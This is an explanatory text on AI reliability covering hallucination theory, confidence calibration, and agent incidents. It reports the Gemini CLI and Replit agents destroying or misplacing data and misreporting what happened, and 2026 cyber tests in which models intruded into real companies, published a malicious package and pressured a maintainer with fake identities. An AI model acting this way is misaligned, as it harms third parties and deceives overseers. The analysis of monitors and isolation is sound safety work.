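Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many are missing, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. By a theorem based on this estimate, the base model's error rate on birthdays is then at least 18%, minus any miscalibration.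 Country capitals appear many times each, and models rarely get them wrong.

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth beyond the documents and counts as a fact whatever the document distribution can contain. The 2025 version separates valid texts from errors, but the separation is fixed, so it leaves out the frozen model's problem, in which "Alvarez holds the office" was valid in September and false by February.

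Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable. They describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. According to the theorem, such a program cannot have a small $\delta$, which means it cannot be calibrated in the sense of closely matching the training text. It can still be right about how often its answers are correct.

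### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this goal, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore scores higher on average by guessing, which has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, than by declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

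OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins by two points, although it makes almost three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and scoring it accordingly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

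$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) - (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p - t$. So answering is better than declining exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$:

| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Expected score at $p = 0.6$ | at $p = 0.8$ | at $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

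Declining is best when the expected score from answering is negative. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1 per error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −51. Both would have done better by declining every question, though nobody had told them that errors would be penalized.

The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) tested whether models change how often they decline to answer when the question states the scoring rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With one exception, the models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. When each error lost 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative scores, so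 each would have scored higher by declining every question.

They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a 1-point penalty for each error, the same change raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28. This supports the argument about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from them.

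The scoring rule also can't make $p$ accurate. If the frozen election model's confidence is 96%, it will answer even at a threshold of 0.9. It is right 60% of the time on the offices that held elections, so its average score on them is −3.

### What an outside observer can learn

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) consider a supervisor who sees the question and the text of a model's answer, but not the model's activations, its token probabilities or the documents it retrieved. The supervisor can check an answer against the world only if the check fits within a fixed budget. They conclude that no such supervisor can reliably distinguish honest answers from plausible fabrications, regardless of the model's size or training.

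Two theorems support this. The representation theorem concerns a model that receives only a question, such as what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. It compares a world where the study exists with one where there is no such researcher. An honest model must give the study's conclusion with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ in the first world and decline with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ in the second. But the model receives the same question in both worlds, so its probabilities are the same, as in the two-worlds argument. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, it would have to answer at least 90% of the time and also decline at least 90% of the time, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5.

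The learning theorem concerns whether training could teach a model to behave differently in the two worlds, which is possible in principle because the model can retrieve documents. If checking a plausible answer takes more resources than the supervisor has in either world, the supervisor sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward, so training changes the model in the same way. Mason and Anand conclude that the model cannot learn to give the answer in one world and decline in the other. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. For the learning theorem, they used Lean to verify only that the changes are identical, and the step from there to what the model can learn is informal.

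The representation theorem is correct, but its proof doesn't involve the supervisor. The theorem limits any model that receives only the question, however much of the model's inner workings the supervisor can see. But a model that looks up Dr Yamamoto in a reliable index can answer in one world and decline in the other, even if its only output is text. Mason and Anand remark that the impossibility still holds with retrieval as long as the supervisor sees only text. The proof doesn't support this, because it assumes that the model's probabilities depend on the question alone.

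This matters for their proposed remedy, which is to give the supervisor the model's entropy along with its text. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 when one has 0.99 and the other 0.01. If a model receives only the question, its entropy depends on the question and the weights, so it is also the same in both worlds. Entropy therefore doesn't avoid the impossibility, although Mason and Anand present it as a way to do so. If the study's existence changed the training text and therefore the weights, the entropy could differ, but so could the model's answers, and the theorem would no longer apply.

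The learning theorem concerns the supervisor, but only for answers that take too much work to check. Training on questions that are easier to check also changes the weights, and a habit of declining to answer could carry over to the harder ones. Mason and Anand place retraining for honesty outside their scope, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the result holds for any training procedure. Nobody can tell a true answer from a fabricated one if the texts are identical, but the texts often differ. In Mason and Anand's tests, answer length alone distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.63.

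### Retrieval

The representation theorem gives much better support to State Exteriority, Mason and Anand's principle that a system must condition its answers on the external state of the world and not just on the question. Since observations of that state can be wrong, they require sources with their own guarantees, such as curated databases or sensor data. Their experiments did not vary this condition, so only the argument supports it.

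Retrieval, in which a model receives documents from a search before it answers, is the most common way to follow the principle. Suppose the frozen model gives Brandt a 30% chance of holding the office, and a search then returns a page that names Brandt. If such a page would turn up 95% of the time when Brandt holds the office and 2% of the time when Alvarez does, the probability that Brandt holds it rises to

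$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 0.95$$

The page is strong evidence, but its strength depends on the 2% figure, which would be much higher for a website that publishes unchecked text from language models. A second page copied from the first would add no evidence, although the model might treat it as confirmation.

A search that finds nothing is also ambiguous, because Dr Yamamoto's study may not exist or the search engine may not have indexed it. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess in this situation, and that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word. Mason and Anand observe that models with retrieval still make up citations, since finding related documents doesn't establish that a claim is true.

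### How well confidence predicts errors

When no outside source is available, entropy or stated confidence could still be useful for choosing which answers to check. To test entropy, Mason and Anand put 200 questions to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half had known answers, and half had none, such as questions about invented diseases or future events. The models answered correctly or declined appropriately 75.8% of the time. Mason and Anand then simulated checking a fraction of the answers, chosen by length, by entropy, or by entropy plus a lookup for citations:

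| Share checked | Random choice (expected) | Length | Entropy | Entropy and citation lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% |

The random column is based on the assumption that every check corrects an error. Entropy is a better guide than length, by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, and is easy to export. Its AUC of 0.757 measures how well it separates questions that have answers from questions that don't, not how well it separates correct answers from wrong ones. In five other models, some much larger, the AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

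Entropy also fails on made-up citations, which had lower entropy than real ones, perhaps because a model can write "Smith et al., 2024" fluently without recalling any particular paper. The paper is inconsistent about fabrications in general, giving them high entropy in one figure caption and low entropy in another. Mason and Anand acknowledge that entropy measures confidence in generating text, and that a firm "I don't know" can look the same as a firm correct answer.

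Their most striking claim is that models state the highest confidence when they are fabricating. They report AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence, which is worse than chance and would mislead users unless they reversed it. But they give no sample size for this result, and there appears to be no independent replication. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers partial support, since it finds stated confidence uninformative in small models but not inverted. It reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time whether or not they are right, and that entropy is more informative.

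*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence can be miscalibrated because it is just more generated text. The model learns how people express confidence, which need not match how often the model is right. It may still contain better information about its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes on activations and found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, nearly orthogonal to the direction that encodes stated confidence. Adjusting the activations so that the stated number matched this signal improved calibration.

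Results for frontier models vary with the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six of them on identifying a teenager's writing. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed consistently between models, so stated confidence mostly reflected which model had answered.

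*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 frontier models 200 questions and scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better. Two models beat the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. Even a fairly accurate model can do worse than this kind of baseline if it is overconfident. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.19, while a model that is right 70% of the time and always states 100% scores 0.30. Calibration generally improved with more reasoning and larger models, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better.

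Models also differ greatly in how often they decline to answer when they should. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species and allowed them to answer "NA". Models still classified between 0.5% (gpt-5-nano) and 92% (a small Llama model) of the invented species. The larger gpt-5 classified 2.5%. These figures cover only invented names, so a model that answered "NA" to everything would get a perfect score.

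Forecasting success on unsolved problems is harder because the model can't have memorised the answers. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It assigned a probability to each and, after an audit removed 13, attempted the other 87. The AUC of its forecasts was 0.714. A mathematician who had time to read only some of the attempted proofs could use the forecasts to decide where to start, but would still have to check each proof they read.

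## The Gemini CLI file loss of 2025: an unchecked command

Unlike a chatbot that wrongly names Alvarez, an agent that makes a similar mistake about its surroundings may act on it before anyone notices. In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's coding agent to move some files into a new folder. The agent ended the session by telling him that it had permanently lost them. News sites repeated the story, but Gupta apparently found the files later, elsewhere on his disk. The agent was therefore wrong about both where the files had gone and whether they still existed.

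### The session

Gemini CLI runs a language model from a computer's command line. The model writes commands, and the program executes them and returns the output. According to a Mashable report quoted on Slashdot, Gupta is a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, not a developer. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder it was working in and move the folder's contents to "anuraag_xyz project".

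A Hacker News discussion of his post, which frontpage reproduces, quotes parts of the session and describes others:

1. The agent reported that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The command `mkdir` creates a folder, and `..` means one level up, which should have been the Desktop.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file. The files disappeared from the project folder. The subfolders stayed behind, so the agent moved them separately.
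4. Gupta found no new folder on his Desktop and asked the agent to reverse its actions. It couldn't find the files and announced that it had lost them.

The session establishes that the files left the project folder, but not where they went.

### Gupta's explanation and his correction

Gupta wrote the technical analysis in his post with the help of AI, and said he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command line works. According to the analysis, `mkdir` failed and the agent carried on as if it had succeeded.

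The consequences depend on the `move` command, which has two functions. If the destination is an existing folder, `move` puts the file in that folder under its old name. If nothing with that name exists, `move` treats the last part of the destination as a new name for the file. So if the folder was missing, `move notes.txt "..\anuraag_xyz project"` would put a file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the Desktop, with the contents of notes.txt. Gupta's analysis supposed that Windows did this to every file in turn, each one overwriting the last. With three example files, the result would be:

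| Step | What the agent assumed | What Gupta's analysis supposed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Project folder holds notes.txt, app.py and data.csv | The same |
| `mkdir` | Desktop has an empty new folder | Desktop has no new folder |
| Move notes.txt | New folder holds notes.txt | Desktop has a file named "anuraag_xyz project" with the contents of notes.txt |
| Move app.py | New folder holds notes.txt and app.py | That file now has the contents of app.py, and notes.txt is lost |
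| Move data.csv | New folder holds all three | That file now has the contents of data.csv, and the other two are lost |

The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* and WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) both give this version, and neither includes a correction.

Several details don't fit the analysis. Commenters on Hacker News pointed out that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name and shows an error. It also normally asks before overwriting a file, though not when the command runs from a batch file. If the analysis were right, the last file should still have been on the Desktop under its new name, but one commenter noted that the session's output showed no such file.

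The strongest evidence is a reply by Gupta on GitHub, where he had reported the bug. According to a commenter who quoted it, Gupta had found the files in the root of his C drive and said that the agent's responses and later analyses by Gemini and Claude had misled him. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits the behaviour of `move` better than the claim that the files were overwritten.

More likely, a folder did exist, but not on the Desktop. If Windows refuses to move several files to a missing folder, the files could have left the project only if the destination existed. One commenter disagreed and said that `move` creates the missing folder, but then the files would also have ended up in a folder. Another suggested that the shell, the program that interprets the commands, had started in an unexpected location, so `..` led somewhere else. Nobody appears to have established why the files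 went to the C drive.

Other coding tools have had faults of this kind. In *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, reiz_fizz, a user of the coding program Cursor, reported that commands ran in a different folder from the one the agent had requested. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and said that a misleading line in the tool's output kept the agent from detecting it.

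### The agent's confession

The most quoted part of the episode is the agent's apology, in which it accused itself of "gross incompetence". It also blamed `mkdir`, which it said had "likely failed silently", but it had no record of that failure. It generated this explanation from the same commands and outputs that had misled it, without searching the rest of the disk. The transcript could have been the same whether the files were intact on the C drive or gone, so the apology was not evidence of either. Claude's analysis added little if it relied on the same transcript.

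Commenters disagreed about whether to ask an agent why it made a mistake. One argued that a model can read a long transcript much faster than a person, and may notice that a command's output was missing or cut short. Another suggested asking a model to explain its actions in an invented transcript, because it will give reasons for things it never did. Both points seem right. A model's explanation can suggest where to look, but in this case Gupta had to search the disk to find out what happened.

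A few days before Gupta's post appeared, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database containing live business data while working for Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Unlike Gupta's files, the database was really gone. By Lemkin's account, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but it worked when he tried it. WinBuzzer confirms that he recovered the data. The agent's claim could have led a less persistent user to give up. Restoring a backup into a separate, empty database would have tested the claim without risking other data.

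### Read-after-write verification

WinBuzzer reports that Gupta blamed the loss on the lack of a read-after-write check, in which a separate query reads the result of each command that changes something, and the next command runs only if that result is the intended one. This diagnosis still makes sense if `mkdir` created a folder in the wrong place, but the check would then have to confirm the folder's location as well as its existence.

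A useful query gives a different answer when something has gone wrong. After `mkdir`, there were at least three possibilities:

| Query | Folder is on the Desktop | Folder doesn't exist | Folder is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did `mkdir` report an error? | No | Normally yes | No |
| Does `..\anuraag_xyz project` exist? | Yes | No | Yes, if the shell starts from the same unexpected location |
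| Does the folder exist at its full Desktop address? | Yes | No | No |

A full path, such as `C:\Users\Anuraag\Desktop\anuraag_xyz project`, doesn't depend on where the shell starts. Checking for the folder at that path would have exposed the error whether the folder was missing or in the wrong place. Gupta effectively did this check when he looked at his Desktop, but the agent had already moved everything.

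The check belongs between `mkdir` and `move`, because a check after the move might detect lost files but couldn't bring them back. For valuable files, it is safer to copy them, compare the copies with the originals, and only then delete the originals. The program that executes the commands should enforce these checks, so that they happen whether or not the model requests them. That program also needs permission to read every place where the agent can write. Gemini CLI repeatedly reported to Gupta that it could read only the project folder, although its commands had moved his files out of that folder.

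A success code from the command is a weaker check. One Hacker News commenter used the equivalent Linux command to move a single file to a folder that didn't exist. Linux renamed the file and returned 0, the same success code it would have returned if the folder had existed and the file had moved into it.

A simple precaution is to end the destination with a backslash, as in `..\anuraag_xyz project\`, which requires the destination to be a folder. When another commenter tried this with a missing folder, Windows moved nothing and reported an error. Because `move` does the check itself, there is also less time for another program to delete the folder between the check and the move. But the backslash doesn't help if `..` refers to the wrong folder.

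### A check of the wrong property

In other commands, a final backslash can be dangerous. A user's report on Cursor's forum, *[Windows] Agent Shell*, describes an incident on 28 July 2026 in which an agent using Grok 4.5 tried to delete a temporary folder. The command had a backslash immediately before a quotation mark. Some software reads that combination as an ordinary quotation mark, not as the end of the folder's name. According to the user, the command therefore began deleting from the top of the D drive instead. Windows recorded about 210,000 file deletions in roughly 40 seconds.

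The agent did check the result. It found that the temporary folder still existed and concluded that the cleanup had failed, but that check couldn't show that the command had deleted files everywhere else. The error output had already listed folders at the top of the drive, which should have stopped the agent. The account comes from one user, although it includes the software version and the deletion count from the Windows log.

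To catch damage like this, a check has to cover everything the command changed. Another user proposed such a check for Google's coding tool Antigravity in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*. The tool would stop automatically when many source files suddenly became empty or much smaller. The user also found that the Undo button didn't restore the files, so developers need to test recovery features before users have to rely on them.

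The most systematic evidence comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, in which Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026 of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed damage, and the rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses that might allow harm. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, acknowledged the damage and apologised in 21%, and made false claims about what had happened in 11%. The figures don't measure how often agents damage files in ordinary use, because people rarely report sessions in which everything worked, but they do suggest that an agent's silence is poor evidence that its commands succeeded.

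Zhong and colleagues' remedy is YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It shows the agent what each command changed, including changes the agent didn't ask about, and lets the agent return to an earlier snapshot. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so it left them in place, though the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less input from the user.

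The user can compare a complete list of changes with the request before anything becomes permanent, which Gupta had no chance to do. The agent can't determine from the list which changes the user wanted.

### Labelling each command

The software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus has tried making an agent state the purpose of each command before the command runs. The agent must choose one of seven labels, such as gathering information, changing state, testing a hypothesis or verifying finished work, and give a reason. If either is missing, the program rejects the command and returns an error to the model.

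The label depends on the command's purpose. A programmer might run the same tests to find out whether a suspected fault exists or to confirm that a repair worked, and a record of the commands alone wouldn't distinguish these cases. Labels also allow some automatic checks. If the agent labels a command as gathering information but the command would delete a file, the program can refuse it without understanding the rest of the task.

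The published trial covered only two programming tasks. A frontier model completed one in 8 tool calls and the other in 15, and passed the benchmark's checks on both. In the longer task, 10 calls gathered information, 4 changed something and 1 verified the result. Monperrus reports no comparison with the same model working without labels, so the trial can't show whether the labels prevented any mistakes.

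A failed run with a weaker model better shows how the labels could help. In its stated reason for one command, the agent wrote that the correct number of customers was four, but the task's instructions implied seven. A supervisor reading the reasons could have caught the error before the final test did.

When handling Gupta's request, a program could use the labels to require a verification after every change of state and block `move` until the model had run one. But the model would still choose what to verify. If it checked only whether `..\anuraag_xyz project` existed, the program might accept the result and let `move` send the files to the C drive.

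## The Claude cyber tests of 2026: real systems taken for a simulation

Gemini CLI was wrong about the location of a folder. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models made a larger mistake about their surroundings. Their developer, Anthropic, had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access, and they broke into the systems of real organisations.

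### The incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can attack computers. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some of the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

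Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the timeline. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. That incident had a different cause, an unknown software flaw that the models exploited. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic published the report on 30 July.

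The review covered 141,006 runs and found intrusions in six:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, came across a real company with nearly the same name, and took data from that company's systems.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting its fictional target to install it. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
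- In one run, an internal research model lost contact with its target, looked for alternatives, and entered an unrelated company's systems before it stopped.

Six in 141,006 is a small share, but it doesn't measure how often a model with an open connection attacks someone. The 141,006 runs are those in which access was possible, whether or not the model found it.

The review also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic reported that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter flagged. The search found no other case of similar severity, so the total stands at seven runs.

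All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the evaluation supply chain, not in four separate model failures. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* supports this, reporting that OpenAI said a misconfiguration at Irregular had let its models onto the internet too. The shared supplier explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they responded so differently once there.

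### False beliefs and ignored ones

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. If a false belief explains an action, correcting the belief should change the action. Since July, Anthropic's researchers had used this test by restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence, and counting how often the models took the same action.

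When researchers asked Opus 4.7 at various points in the transcript, it identified the company it had found as real 89% of the time. But 75% of the time it also said it was authorised, usually because it assumed the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the company's website (69% of reruns before, 67% after). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in most of those reruns the model only read data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

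The model was therefore right about reality but wrong about permission. This error was easy to correct. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It raised the issue unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that the internet looked real and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. But models are used after their training ends, so they will also encounter unexpectedly late dates in real use. The February date would be just as unexpected for the frozen election model, even though Brandt would still be in office.

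To measure this bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions during the run. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not read that the internet was unavailable. Researchers also asked the copies directly whether the outputs came from real systems, while the model in the run often didn't address the question.

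The reruns provide better evidence. Adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. Its stated belief that the target was simulated was false, but that can't fully explain the attack, because the model often continued after writing that the target might be real.

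The research model did more to check whether its environment was real. After its target shut down automatically, the model tested its connection, reasoned for about 50,000 tokens and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. Much later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately, because only the newest of the three had stopped. The reruns make this less convincing. When restarted from the point where it had recognised the company, the research model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. With an invented company name, it never stopped. When researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it always stopped. Since the model acted correctly once it was sure the situation was real, it seems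 to have failed mainly because it seldom became sure.

If every ten actions gave the model an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a $1 - 0.945^{10} \approx 43\%$ chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent. If a run that misses one opportunity to stop tends to miss the next, the attack could go on indefinitely.

The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but another misconfiguration kept the command for doing so from working. It then entered outside systems that it took to be part of the exercise, though it never called them simulated. Like Opus 4.7, it was mistaken about what the exercise included. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

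### Why the transcript may not settle it

In these tests, a model's only information about its surroundings is its transcript, which consists of the prompt and the outputs of its commands. A good enough replica of the internet would produce the same transcript, so the two-worlds argument applies. Designers of cyber tests deliberately include realistic details, so a website's realistic appearance is weak evidence that it is real.

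Weak evidence can add up. Suppose the prompt leaves a model 99% sure that it has no internet connection. If it then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a replica, the odds of a real connection rise from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to about 50%. Mythos 5 didn't let its evidence accumulate. When it found many real internet addresses, it wrote that the simulation was very elaborate, and when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. If a model treats every sign of reality as a sign of a better simulation, no observation can count against its belief that it is in one. Roxanne's no-lose test of her fuel gauge has the same fault.

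Asking the operators might not have helped either. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the connection was closed, so they would have given the wrong answer unless someone had tested it.

Investigators face a similar problem, because the transcript may not show what the model believed. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description indicated a real one. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise, so its statements depended partly on their apparent audience. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to Anthropic's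 transcripts and staff.

### The British tests

The false statement about internet access cannot explain a similar incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of cyber exercises with seven models. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

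In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks this mistake encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because some agents that had the necessary instructions behaved the same way.

AISI called the evidence mixed and said it could not be certain when an agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes one agent's reasoning, which described the code-sharing site GitHub as "genuinely real". The agent apparently still took the developers on the site to be part of the test. A model can therefore recognize that the computers are real and still mistake the people for part of a test. A monitor that checks only whether the model thinks it is on the real internet would miss this mistake.

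### How sure should a model be?

Suppose that continuing an exercise has a benefit of 1 if the target is simulated and a harm of 50 if it is real, while stopping is worth 0 in both cases. If the target is real with probability $p$, the expected value of continuing is

$$(1-p) \times 1 - p \times 50 = 1 - 51p$$

This is negative when $p$ is greater than $1/51$, or about 2%. A model that is 95% sure it is in a simulation should therefore stop.

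Researchers at Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for this probability at the point in the transcript where it first tried to register an account with the package registry, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was proceeding, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less, although it had learned nothing new about its target. With the numbers above, continuing is worth −1.55 at 5% and 0.49 at 1%, so the revision could reverse the decision. The model also argued that registering an account was not the harmful step. That is reasonable, because the harm of 50 comes from publishing the package, but in the actual run the model went on to publish it.

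When researchers offered Opus 4.7 three explanations of the system, it gave an average probability of 25% to the relevant one, that the company was real and had no connection with the exercise. At that probability, the expected value of continuing was −11.75.

The calculation assumes that the model's probability is accurate and that attacking a real target has no benefit. The values 1 and 50 are illustrative. With a harm of 5, the threshold would be 1/6, or about 17%, and with a harm of 1,000 it would be about 0.1%. Reading a public web page and deleting a customer's account therefore need different thresholds, even within the same run.

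A model can also be too cautious. If one target in 1,000 is real, continuing against all 1,000 is worth $999 - 50 = 949$, while always stopping is worth nothing. If a model abandoned every cyber test, its developer could not find out what the model could do for an attacker.

Often the best choice is to pause while somebody checks the connection. If the check costs 0.1 and always gives the right answer, its expected value is $(1-p) - 0.1$, because the model continues only when the target is simulated:

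| Probability that the target is real | Continue | Pause for a check | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 5% | −1.55 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 25% | −11.75 | 0.65 | 0 |

With these numbers, checking is best whenever the probability is between 0.2% and 90%. That range is so wide that the model doesn't need a precise estimate, but it needs a way to pause. In one set of reruns, researchers told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and in every run it did so within four turns of losing its target.

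### Isolation outside the model

A sealed test environment protects other people's computers whatever the model believes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of its testing partners. By default, a cyber test should have no connection except to the model, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The partner should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

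Anthropic also wants prompts to state limits as instructions, not as claims. The claim "You do not have internet access" was false. A model that finds a working connection after reading it has to decide whether the claim is wrong or the connection is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" applies in either case, so the model can obey it without first deciding whether the connection is real.

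Instructions alone are not enough. In reruns, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% of the time after it had taken three more turns. Blocking a connection remains effective as the transcript grows.

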